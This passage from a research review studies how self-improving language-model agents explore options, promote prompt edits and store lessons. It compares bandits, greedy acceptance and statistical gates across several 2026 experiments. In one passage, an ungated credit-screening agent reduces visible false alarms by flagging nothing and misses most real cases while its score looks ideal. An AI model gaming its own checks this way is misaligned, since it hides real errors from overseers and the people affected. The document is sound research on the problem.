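Only the version with averages, a hint and reasoning avoided both problems. Ten runs without a failure are weak evidence, since that could easily happen with a true failure rate of 20%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore ran 40 more games of 200 presses, in which the failure rate was 3%, compared with 12% when a raw list of results replaced the averages. That is roughly one failed run against five, and a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The successful version had a median reward of 0.54 in these games, slightly below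 greedy choice at 0.60 and well below UCB at 0.70. It kept trying the best button, but 200 presses were too few for the benefit to show in its reward.

GPT-4 also did well with most versions of the prompt in an easier game with four buttons, where the best button gave a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. Greedy choice usually works there too, because a few results are enough to show which button is best, so success in an easy game is weak evidence that a model can explore. Self-written prompts often differ in score by only a few points, so choosing among them is harder than either game.

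Later tests also found that models needed help using their past results. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe work by Park and colleagues in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o succeeded at the five-button game with a prompt that gave more weight to results from buttons the model had been unlikely to pick. Without that weighting, GPT-4o again abandoned the best button and GPT-4 spread its presses too evenly. In games where the best option depends on the situation, two other groups improved models' choices by showing the models a random sample of past results or examples of good exploration, but standard algorithms still did better.

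### Newer models with complete records

*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) tested a more realistic choice with newer models. A personal assistant has 60 skills, six in each of ten areas such as travel and finance. A user who asks for a coffee may have a favourite ordering service but not mention it. The assistant picks a skill, learns whether the user wanted that one, and moves on to the next request.

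Each experiment simulates 50 users with 500 requests each and is repeated three times, so the assistant makes about 50 choices per user in each area. One request in ten names a skill other than the user's favourite, and the assistant should then use the named skill. In one version of the test, every user has a single favourite per area. In the other, users have mixed preferences and the right skill for each request is drawn at random from the user's own mix, so the assistant would make mistakes even with a perfect record of the user's preferences.

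Gan and colleagues count every wrong choice as regret, including unavoidable ones. The table gives the average number of wrong choices out of 500 with GPT-5.2 as the language model.

| Who chooses | Single favourite | Mixed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no record | 376.0 | 375.5 |
| Model with the last five successes | 371.5 | 373.5 |
| Model with the full record | 208.7 | 316.0 |
| Greedy counting | 162.4 | 327.2 |
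| Bandit | 137.1 | 279.2 |
| Model that reads the bandit's beliefs | 266.0 | 327.1 |
| Greedy counting, model can override | 107.2 | 286.5 |
| Bandit, model can override | 122.4 | 256.8 |

Without a record, GPT-5.2 was right about 25% of the time. An assistant would do equally well by following the 10% of requests that name a skill and guessing among six skills for the rest (10% + 90%/6 = 25%).

A list of the last five successes barely helped. The list leaves out failures, so if the model's usual choice keeps failing, the list gives it no reason to try something else. An agent that saves only its successful methods could keep repeating a failing choice for the same reason.

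The full record shows how often each skill has succeeded and how often the assistant has tried it. Stronger models made better use of it. With a single favourite, Qwen3-30B made 269.5 wrong choices, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 245.1 and GPT-5.2 208.7. But GPT-5.2 made 46 more mistakes than greedy counting, which doesn't use the request's text and so gets most requests that name a skill wrong. With mixed preferences, GPT-5.2 did slightly better than greedy counting but worse than the bandit.

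Gan and colleagues also checked whether the skill with the best record was the user's real favourite. After 500 requests, the two matched in 67.5% of cases for GPT-5.2, 87.3% for greedy counting and 99.9% for the bandit. In many of the other cases, GPT-5.2 had probably rarely tried the favourite. The measure isn't exact, because a skill also gains successes when a request names it.

Greedy counting applies greedy choice to skills, and its failures look like ordinary lock-in. One request in ten names a skill other than the favourite, so about a tenth of favourites fail their first trial, and greedy counting may never try them again. This would explain most of the 12.7% of cases in which it didn't identify the favourite.

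These results don't directly show whether models have become better at exploring since 2024, because the tasks are different. GPT-4 succeeded at the button game only when its prompt included the averages, a hint to explore, and room to reason. GPT-5.2 might also do better with a different prompt.

### Who makes the final decision

In the best-performing designs, a bandit or a simple count chooses the skill, and the language model only checks whether the request explicitly names one. If it does, the assistant uses the named skill instead.

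The same bandit does much worse as an adviser. With a single favourite, GPT-5.2 made 266.0 wrong choices when it read the bandit's beliefs and made the final choice itself, compared with 122.4 when it could only override the bandit. The bandit alone made 137.1, so it did better without GPT-5.2 than as its adviser. The difference was larger with Qwen3-30B, at 344.2 wrong choices against 135.7.

This comparison keeps the type of bandit the same but changes more than who decides. The beliefs shown to the model include the bandit's uncertainty bonus, so a skill the assistant has hardly tried can look like one the user prefers. The model's choices also determine what the bandit learns next, so poor choices make the bandit's later advice worse.

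Comparing greedy counting with the bandit when both allow overrides shows what exploration adds. With a single favourite, greedy counting made 9 to 16 fewer mistakes than the bandit with all three models. One success is usually enough to identify a single favourite, so the bandit's extra exploration is mostly wasted. Gan and colleagues write that the bandit's advantage with Qwen3-30B grows from 9.4 in this setting to 38 when preferences are most evenly spread, but in their results the 9.4 is greedy counting's lead over the bandit.

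With mixed preferences, the bandit made about 30 fewer mistakes than greedy counting with each model. Even a favourite skill is often wrong with such preferences, and greedy counting can stop choosing it after a few bad results. Exploration may not explain the whole difference, because the bandit also uses the wording of the request and greedy counting doesn't.

Gan and colleagues then made the feedback less reliable, using Qwen3-30B and mixed preferences. The table again counts wrong choices out of 500.

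| Feedback | Greedy counting with override | Bandit with override |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 292.0 | 262.1 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 324.2 | 322.0 |
| Missing half the time | 308.5 | 305.5 |
| Accurate, but preferences change halfway | 334.3 | 303.8 |

The bandit's lead of 30 almost disappears when one result in five is wrong, or when half are missing. Many agents learn from a judge model that is wrong at least one time in five. For these agents, better scoring may help more than a better rule for dividing trials, at least over a few hundred choices.

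Exploration helped most when preferences changed. On new requests after the change, the bandit with override was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 29.6% for greedy counting with override. Greedy counting kept using success rates from before the change. The bandit's uncertainty bonus led it to try other skills again once the old ones began to fail.

A bandit is a poor way to choose a skill when the request shows which one is best. Gan and colleagues replaced some ordinary requests with ones that described what the right skill could do without naming it. When a third of ordinary requests contained such a clue, the bandit with override was still slightly ahead of the plain model, with 254 wrong choices against 270. When two thirds contained one, the plain model made 149 wrong choices and the bandit with override made 235. When all of them contained one, the plain model made 36, and giving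 it the full record raised that to 135. An agent choosing between a billing prompt and a technical prompt may therefore do better by reading the question than by consulting past success rates.

### Lists that keep growing

In the button and skill experiments, every option is available from the start, so they don't show whether a bandit would still beat greedy choice if a proposer kept adding new options, each of which would take trials from the others.

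PDO and ProTeGi add candidates during the search, but the evidence about them is limited. The ProTeGi test covers only three rounds. PDO's proof that it eventually settles on a winning prompt assumes a fixed list of K prompts, and the bound on its regret grows with K². A prompt added late also has few duels left to compare it with the others.

A poor choice also matters more when new candidates build on old ones, because picking the wrong parent in a prompt-writing loop affects every candidate that descends from it. In the skill experiment, picking the wrong skill spoils only one request and leaves the other skills unchanged. Testing this would mean running the same proposer for dozens of rounds under different allocation rules and scoring each promoted prompt on new tasks. It would also take many repeated runs, because a single lucky parent could decide the result. The number of model calls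 required is a serious obstacle. Krishnamurthy and colleagues needed about 200,000 calls to test GPT-3.5 on games of 100 presses, in which the model had only four or five buttons to choose from and nothing to write.

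## Experiments on rules for promotion

Once a candidate has a score, the agent must promote or reject it, and two studies from 2026 compared rules for making that choice. In June, ZayxShawn reported that PACE, a betting test that the agent can check after every task, blocked nearly all the useless changes that greedy acceptance let through. In October, Hu and Tang reported that agents using stricter rules ended their runs no better off than agents using greedy acceptance, and sometimes much worse off. The studies differed greatly in the size of the improvements available to their agents, and they measured different outcomes.

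### One planted improvement

ZayxShawn used small open Qwen2.5 models to solve grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. Only the system prompt could change. In each round, a separate language model suggested one edit, and the acceptance rule compared the edited prompt with the current one on the same 40 tasks every round. ZayxShawn then checked each decision on 120 audit tasks that the rule did not use. A promotion counted as false if accuracy on the audit tasks stayed the same or fell, and as harmful if it fell.

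In the first experiment, ZayxShawn added a damaging instruction to the starting prompt. Removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, so every run had one very large improvement available among many edits that did little. The table gives averages over five runs for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The fixed-size test compares the two prompts on a set number of tasks and checks the result once.

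| Model | Rule | Promotions per run | False | Harmful | Real gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 |
| 1.5B | Fixed-size test | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 |
| 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 |
| 3B | Fixed-size test | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 |

In every run, PACE promoted the planted improvement and nothing else. The fixed-size test did equally well. Almost any reasonable test would have found this improvement, because a gain of 57 points means about 23 more correct answers on 40 tasks, and PACE needs only eight straight wins to promote a change.

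With the larger model, greedy acceptance ended 20 points behind PACE on average, but its results had a standard deviation of 30 points between runs. A harmful promotion greatly reduced accuracy in some runs but not in others. ZayxShawn considers the difference in averages too uncertain with five runs and claims only that PACE is more reliable. PACE also needed fewer evaluations, because it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With the smaller model, it used 1,712 evaluations, 18% fewer than the 2,080 that greedy acceptance used.

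ZayxShawn then varied the settings, using 20 to 80 selection tasks and error levels from 1% to 10%. PACE found the improvement at every setting without a false promotion, while 33% to 53% of greedy promotions were false. These results show little about how PACE would perform with smaller gains, because even at the 1% level it needs only 12 straight wins, and the planted improvement produces about twice that many on 40 tasks.

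In a milder, more informative version of the experiment, ZayxShawn replaced the damaging instruction with one that only discouraged reasoning, so that removing it was worth about 18 points. PACE still made no false promotions, but greedy acceptance gained more on average, 18 points compared with 14, even though 17% of its promotions were harmful. PACE's average of 14 could mean that about one run in five missed the improvement altogether.

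### No improvement to find

The second experiment had no planted improvement. The agent chose its words partly at random, as deployed agents usually do, so the same prompt could score differently each time. ZayxShawn switched this randomness off for the audit. The table shows the results of greedy acceptance, averaged over three runs per model.

| Model | Promotions per run | False | Change in real accuracy, points |
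|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 |
| 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 |
| 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 |

PACE promoted one change across three runs with each of the two smaller models and none with the largest, and accuracy stayed within about a point of its starting value. The fixed-size test promoted nearly as few changes.

ZayxShawn reports a 33% false-promotion rate for PACE with both smaller models. PACE made only one promotion with each model, and the rate for a single promotion can only be 0% or 100%. The 33% is therefore presumably an average over three runs, with the two runs that had no promotions counted as zero. If so, the one promotion was false for both models.

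Greedy acceptance made many more mistakes, but most had little effect on accuracy. Only the weakest model's loss, 4.9 points with a standard deviation of 3.0, was larger than the variation between runs. The 3B model's 13 promotions a run were all false, but its accuracy did not change, because edits with no effect also count as false. Such an agent still wastes evaluations and keeps changing its instructions for no reason.

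Some of the false promotions were probably small improvements that the audit missed. If two prompts get different results on 10% of tasks, a gain measured on 120 tasks has a typical error of 2.9 points. A prompt that is really 2 points better would then score the same or worse more than a quarter of the time.

ZayxShawn found the same pattern on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Without a planted improvement, greedy acceptance made 12 to 16 promotions a run, while PACE made none. Of the greedy promotions, 67% to 93% were false, and accuracy under greedy acceptance fell by 1 to 3 points or stayed the same.

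### How often rewrites help

Hu and Tang studied improvements that the proposer had to find for itself. Their loops started from a one-sentence instruction and sorted bank messages from the Banking77 collection, sorted questions from the TREC collection into 50 types, or solved GSM8K problems. In a set of instrumented runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate, including the rejected ones, on 600 held-out tasks to measure the quality of the proposals before any rule filtered them.

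| Model and task | First rewrites that helped | Later rewrites that helped | Average effect of later rewrites, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 100% | 8% | −13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 100% | 15% | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | 0% | 4% | −10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Banking77 | 25% | 38% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0% | 39% | −2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TREC | 100% | 7% | −9.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Banking77 | 100% | 20% | −1.0 |

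The percentages for first rewrites are rough because each comes from at most eight candidates, while those for later rewrites come from dozens. The instruction "Classify the question" leaves a lot of room for improvement, and on TREC almost any longer instruction did better. Most later rewrites made things worse. Using a larger model to propose them made little difference. When a 14B model wrote instructions for the 1.5B model, only 9% to 20% of its later rewrites helped.

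These figures depend on the proposer, which wrote a whole new instruction after seeing four mistakes. A proposer that changed one line at a time might do less damage.

Small selection sets were also unreliable for identifying good rewrites. When Hu and Tang chose each round's top-scoring candidate using 16 tasks and then scored it on held-out tasks, it kept between 1% and 51% of its lead over the round's average. Their selection model predicted this share with an average error of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on whether it used the measured distribution of effects or a bell curve.

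### Reported gains and real gains

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study and wrote down their hypotheses before the first run. For each of four combinations of model and task, they tested nine combinations of acceptance rule and selection-set size, with eight runs of each. The mistakes they showed the proposer came from a separate pool of 256 tasks, so a larger selection set gave the rule more accurate scores without giving the proposer more information.

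The clearest result is that greedy loops produced more inflated scores when they had fewer selection tasks. Inflation, the gap between the selection-set score and held-out accuracy, was 13 to 20 points for the final prompts with 16 selection tasks and 1 to 5 points with 256. The difference was about 15 points in three of the four settings and 10.5 points in the fourth, Banking77, where it narrowly missed statistical significance.

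Two other hypotheses about greedy loops had weaker support. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce better prompts, and on TREC they did. Going from 16 tasks to 256 raised the held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points with the 1.5B model and from 14.0 to 20.4 with the 7B model. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Their early runs had suggested that greedy acceptance with 16 tasks would make Banking77 prompts worse than the starting instruction. In the eight new runs, the average change was −0.6 points, and four runs ended lower. The selection-set scores in those runs rose by 12.5 points.

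A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, gained 37 to 39 points on TREC and 13 to 15 on Banking77, whatever the size of the selection set. Nearly all of the gain came in the first round. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from a competent instruction, which is closer to where a developer would start. After that, only 5% of rewrites helped on TREC. On Banking77, 45% of rewrites helped, but only 5% helped by more than 2 points.

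Hu and Tang also tested two prompt optimizers built by other groups. GEPA returns the prompt with the highest score on a validation set that it reuses throughout the search. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of candidate instructions at the start, 16 in this experiment, and uses a statistical model to decide which to try next. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and Qwen3.8-27B wrote the prompts. The table compares the gain on the selection or validation set with the gain on 600 held-out tasks, over eight runs for the loop and five for each optimizer.

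| System and task | 16 tasks: reported | 16 tasks: real | 256 tasks: reported | 256 tasks: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, competent start, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop, competent start, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, one-line start, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, one-line start, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, competent start, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
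| GEPA, competent start, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one-line start, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one-line start, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

In every row the 16-task score overstated the gain, often by more than 15 points. From a competent start, GEPA with 16 tasks appeared to gain 25 points, but its prompts had improved by only 2 to 4. Anyone who uses an optimizer's validation score to measure progress risks the same error. These figures do not cast doubt on the gains in GEPA's own paper, which were measured on separate test sets.

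MIPROv2 gives the clearest evidence that better measurement can lead to better choices. On TREC, it chose from the same 16 instructions in both conditions, but gained twice as much when it scored them on 256 tasks instead of 16. The larger set gave better results in all five runs. In three of the ten runs with 16 tasks, counting both benchmarks, six to nine candidates tied for the top score, and MIPROv2 kept the first one, which was the starting prompt.

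GEPA's real gains did not grow with the validation set, probably because Hu and Tang held the number of evaluations constant. In the runs that started from a one-line prompt, 2,250 evaluations produced a pool of 91 prompts when the validation set had 16 tasks, but only 9 when it had 256. The extra search with 16 tasks seems to have made up for the less accurate measurement, but it required about ten times as many calls to the larger writing model.

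The earlier theory suggested that testing many candidates on few tasks raises the winner's score much more than its real quality. Hu and Tang split 256 evaluations per round in different ways in their own loop, from one candidate on 256 tasks to 16 candidates on 16 tasks each. The final gains differed by less than the variation between runs, so the best split is still unknown.

### Stricter rules over whole runs

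The remaining hypotheses were that stricter acceptance rules would beat greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang tested two of their own against it:

- Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the selection tasks and promotes it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- The Bayes gate uses the average effect and spread of earlier proposals, which Hu and Tang measured in separate pilot runs with the same model and task.

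They also ran McNemar's test at the 5% level on the best candidate, without correcting for having picked the best of four. The table gives the real gain, in points, over the starting instruction with 16 selection tasks.

| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Bayes gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
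| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

Averaged over the four settings, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to +0.1. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, a difference that could be due to chance. Either rule might still help in a particular setting, but these results give no reason to prefer either to greedy acceptance.

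The Bayes gate did worst on GSM8K, where nine of its 15 promotions were harmful. Its information about earlier proposals there came from a single pilot run, and a rule that relies on a pilot can fail badly when the pilot is too small.

McNemar's test promoted only three candidates in 32 runs. Promoting so few sacrificed no accuracy on Banking77, where rewrites seldom helped, but on TREC it lost more than half the gain with the smaller model and nearly all of it with the larger one. Increasing the number of tasks to 64 narrowed the difference on TREC, where McNemar's test gained 14.6 and 13.6 points and greedy acceptance gained 18.5 and 19.8. On GSM8K, McNemar's test gained 2.7 points while greedy acceptance lost 1.1, though both figures are uncertain and Hu and Tang had not planned that comparison.

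This study did not test PACE, but in earlier exploratory runs Hu and Tang had tried an e-process that adjusts its bets as results arrive, with three runs per setting. With 16 TREC tasks and the 1.5B model, it promoted no candidates, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 tasks, it gained 16.0 points, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance, and none of its three promotions was harmful. With the 7B model, it promoted one candidate in three runs and gained 5.9 points, compared with 15.4 for greedy acceptance.

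### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies found broadly similar rates of harmful promotion under greedy acceptance. Across Hu and Tang's four settings with 16 tasks, 19 of 69 greedy promotions (28%) were harmful. In ZayxShawn's planted experiment, the rates were 10% and 33%. Strict tests prevented nearly all harmful promotions in both studies, and McNemar's test allowed none with 16 tasks. The studies differ on how much improvement is lost by using a strict test.

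That loss depends on the size of the improvements. ZayxShawn's planted change added 57 points or more. On TREC, the first rewrites by the Qwen2.5 models added 5 to 7 points on average, or about one extra correct answer in 16. McNemar's test needs at least five wins on those tasks, and PACE needs eight. Greedy loops gained about 14 points by combining several improvements, most of them too small for either test to detect.

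The number of false promotions is also a poor guide to the quality of the final agent, since an agent that never promotes anything makes none. In Hu and Tang's runs, 33% of greedy promotions with 256 selection tasks were harmful, slightly more than with 16, but the final TREC prompts were much better. Most of the harmful promotions did very little damage. Only 11% of promotions with 256 tasks lowered accuracy by 1.8 points or more, compared with 19% with 16 tasks. Gao and colleagues' TRUST rule counts a promotion as false only if the loss reaches a chosen margin, which is closer to what users would notice.

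A rule can also make better individual decisions without producing a better agent. Hu and Tang replayed decisions from their instrumented runs one at a time, drawing new tasks for each. The table shows the average effect of one decision on held-out accuracy, in points.

| Rule | 16 tasks | 64 tasks | 128 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | +0.24 | +0.50 |
| McNemar, 5% level | +0.06 | +0.34 | +0.49 |
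| PACE | +0.02 | +0.25 | +0.43 |
| Bayes gate | +0.28 | +0.52 | +0.66 |
| Always the truly best choice | +1.40 | +1.48 | +1.61 |

With 16 tasks, greedy acceptance did damage, and all the stricter rules avoided this, mainly by promoting less often. The Bayes gate promoted a candidate in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance, and more than half of each rule's promotions were harmful. By 128 tasks, greedy acceptance had caught up with PACE and McNemar's test. The Bayes gate did no better than McNemar's test when Hu and Tang took its pilot from a different task, so a developer can't safely use pilot figures from another project.

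In a whole run, the incumbent's score may be high by luck and already screen out some bad candidates, so a stricter rule has fewer mistakes to prevent. This did not happen in the replay, because it drew new tasks for every decision.

Two of Hu and Tang's results support this explanation. With 16 tasks, the measured gains of promotions over an incumbent that the loop had already selected were too high by 5.2 points on average, while the model for fresh tasks predicted 9.7. They also gave greedy acceptance 64 new TREC tasks every round. It made 33 promotions instead of 16 over three runs, the share of harmful ones rose from 25% to 39%, and the final gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. This second result is only suggestive, because each condition had three runs and the runs with new tasks had fewer usable candidates.

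ZayxShawn's second experiment probably lacked this protection. If the loop had stored the incumbent's score, each promotion would have had to add at least one correct answer out of 40, and 20 promotions would have raised the score by at least 50 points. The loop must therefore have run the incumbent again in later rounds, and the randomness in the incumbent's answers gave each new candidate another chance to win by luck. Hu and Tang scored each prompt once per task and stored the result, and their greedy loops made about two promotions per run with 16 tasks. An agent has more to gain from a strict promotion rule if its answers are partly random and it keeps re-testing its incumbent.

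An incumbent with a lucky score could also block real improvements, but Hu and Tang could not establish how many. In instrumented runs with 256 selection tasks, the share of candidates that outscored the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. Much of this fall came from a drop in real improvements, since the share of candidates that raised held-out accuracy by more than 1.8 points also fell, from 32% to 2.3%. Another 14% of the late candidates had held-out gains between 0 and 1.8 points, which are too small to distinguish from zero even with 600 tasks. If those gains were real, this would be lock-in, because greedy acceptance missed nearly all of them.

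ZayxShawn says PACE is the wrong tool when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one does more harm than promoting a bad change. The TREC loops fit this case. On Banking77 and in ZayxShawn's runs without a planted improvement, there was little real improvement to miss, so a strict test was safe. A developer who doesn't know which case applies could first score a few dozen candidates on a large held-out set, as Hu and Tang did, but that takes far more labelled tasks than most loops use.

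### Choosing on tasks the proposer hasn't seen

Another safeguard keeps the proposer away from the tasks that decide promotions. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) tested RSEA, an agent that uses this safeguard. RSEA keeps notes consisting of a general strategy, a list of skills and step-by-step procedures. In each round, it attempts one group of tasks, rewrites all three parts of the notes based on what happened, and scores the new notes on a second group. It saves them as its best version only if they beat every earlier score, including the score with no notes.

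Nguyen and colleagues use the second group as a selection set, although they call it "held-out", and they choose the best version by greedy acceptance.

The notes helped on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent completes through text commands. Over 134 tasks and five runs, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 64.6% of the time without notes and 69.3% with them. The success rate rose most on tasks that required examining an object, from 6.7% to 26.7%. The notes included an instruction to use a desk lamp first, which the agent had often failed to do.

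Nguyen and colleagues tested the value of separate tasks by having another version of the agent choose its notes using the same tasks it had learned from. This version scored 100% on those tasks and 66.7% on the final test, compared with 67.3% for the version with separate tasks and 63.6% for the agent without notes. The three final-test scores are consistent with 162 attempts each, the number in a related experiment in the same paper. If that was the sample size, the version with separate tasks had one more success than the version without them.

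This supports Hu and Tang's finding that a selection score can be far too high even when the chosen version works reasonably well. It gives almost no support to the claim that separate tasks produce a better agent. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, RSEA's selection score on the separate tasks rose from 20% to 36% over the run, but the gain did not carry over to the final test, where it solved 40.0% of the tasks, compared with 41.7% without notes.

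Nguyen and colleagues make a stronger case for being able to reject every version. On WebShop, a simulated online store, all the new notes lowered the selection score, so RSEA kept none and scored 0.437, about the same as the plain agent's 0.429. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its notes without this check, scored 0.136, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute its collapse to the missing check. But Agent Workflow Memory also lacks the check, and it had the best scores on both WebShop and τ-bench. The content of the notes must also matter, and the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the check.

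*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) tested an agent with and without a gate as it adapted a credit-screening process to changes in how a rule is interpreted. Without the gate, the agent judged its changes by visible failures such as false alarms, which it could reduce by no longer flagging anything. Over 90 runs, it promoted 309 changes that increased the real error. In one group of runs, it missed an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, while its false-alarm rate looked ideal. With the gate, it promoted 144 changes, none of which increased the real error, and missed about 2% of the cases.

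When the rule change called for a higher threshold, reducing false alarms was the right fix, and the version without the gate missed few cases. The gate therefore seems to have helped mostly by catching an error that the other check didn't cover. This supports scoring candidates on every kind of mistake that matters, but it doesn't show how strict the promotion rule should be.

### Checking the final gain on unused tasks

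No acceptance rule in these studies measures how much the agent has really improved. Hu and Tang tested a simple way to estimate this, by scoring the first instruction and the incumbent after 19 rounds on a small set of tasks that the loop had never used. They took the gain on 300 other held-out tasks as the true value. The table covers 151 runs with 16 selection tasks. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and random variation.

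| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias, points | Typical error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-set gain | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection-set gain, corrected for luck | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 unused tasks | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 32 unused tasks | 64 | −0.1 | 7.7 |
| 64 unused tasks | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused tasks | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The correction in the second row shrinks each promoted candidate's lead over its round, using the spread of scores the loop has already recorded, so it needs no extra scoring. It removes most of the average bias but can be badly wrong on a particular task. Under greedy acceptance, its average error ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points across settings. It overcorrected on TREC, where the early gains were real, and undercorrected on Banking77 and GSM8K.

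Testing both prompts on 64 unused tasks takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that the loop uses on its candidates. This removes the average bias because neither prompt was chosen for doing well on those tasks. The remaining error comes from the small number of tasks. If the two prompts give different results on a fifth of the tasks, the typical error is about 5.6 points by the earlier noise formula.

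The check is most useful for loops with small selection sets. With 256 selection tasks, the typical error was 4.7 points for the selection-set gain and 6.7 points for the estimate from 64 unused tasks. With 16 selection tasks, the average real gain was only 6.2 points, so a typical error of 5.7 points leaves it unclear whether a particular run improved. Hu and Tang estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred unused tasks.

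## Experiments on lessons that carry luck or error forward

When a note-taking agent stores a mistaken lesson, that lesson can shape the results from which the agent writes its next ones.

Suppose a support agent can issue refunds with a tool that works 90% of the time or a web form that works 60% of the time. The tool fails once, and the agent writes a lesson to use the form in later sessions. Over the next ten sessions it uses only the form, and about six refunds go through. When the agent summarises those sessions, it finds these successes for the form and none for the tool, so it writes a second lesson recommending the form. The second lesson seems much better supported than the first, but only because the agent stopped using the tool after writing the first.

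This is lock-in again, but the mistake is now stored in several places. Deleting the first lesson leaves the second in memory, along with ten records of sessions that used the form.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish reusing an error from reproducing it. An agent reuses an error when it retrieves a faulty lesson and follows it again. It reproduces the error when it follows the lesson, stores a record of what it did, and later draws a new lesson with the same error from that record. Deleting the faulty lesson stops the reuse, but the agent can still relearn the error from its records.

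### A lesson from one unlucky failure

In *Lessons from Luck*, Kazuki Nakayashiki tested the first step of this loop, in which a chance result becomes a lesson that changes the next decision. The experiment used 256 recurring tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that did the same job at the same cost. A log of each tool's last few hundred runs showed that one had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

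Nakayashiki scripted four earlier runs for each task. The agent picked the better tool in two runs and the worse tool in the other two. With each tool, one run succeeded and one failed with a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson from each run, using slightly modified versions of ReasoningBank's separate instructions for successes and failures.

Next, a new session of the same model read the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first. The memory item was the lesson from that run, the lesson from the run with the opposite outcome, or an irrelevant fact. Nothing else changed, so any difference between these sessions came from the memory item. Nakayashiki published the hypotheses, prompts and analysis code before collecting 90,084 answers from 11 models. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool.

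| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite outcome | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

After the better tool failed by chance, models that read the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models that read an irrelevant fact instead. Both groups knew about the failure, so the failure alone did not cause the increase. The lesson alone had almost no effect either, since models that read it after a successful run chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

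The main measure, which subtracts the small differences in the other conditions, was 11.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 12.6. At the midpoints of the two success ranges, the better tool succeeds about 27 percentage points more often than the worse one. The lesson would therefore lead to about three fewer successes in every 100 runs that follow a chance failure.

The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points in the other half. Without that statement, a model could reasonably suspect that the tool was still broken, so only the 4.2-point effect is clearly an error. The lesson still contained no evidence beyond the log and the previous result.

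Lucky successes had almost no effect on later choices. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, models chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant fact. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank's instruction for failed runs is to explain why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that the agent did something wrong. Nakayashiki did not test this explanation directly. The log may also have kept models from trusting the lucky tool, since it clearly showed that the tool was worse. Few agents have hundreds of recorded runs for each choice, and an agent without them might trust a lucky success.

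Six of the 11 models were clearly affected. After the better tool failed, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse one in 39.1% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Each model read lessons it had written, so it isn't clear whether the weaker models wrote worse lessons or read them less carefully.

Some lessons were sensible, but the agent misapplied them in the next session. For example, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if a backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other tool in the same run. In the next session, the agent applied this to a new run and started with the worse tool. Grok 4.7 made a more obvious mistake when it described a tool's past success rate as "a weak tie-break". Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a failure should be expected in about one run in eight and advised staying with the same tool.

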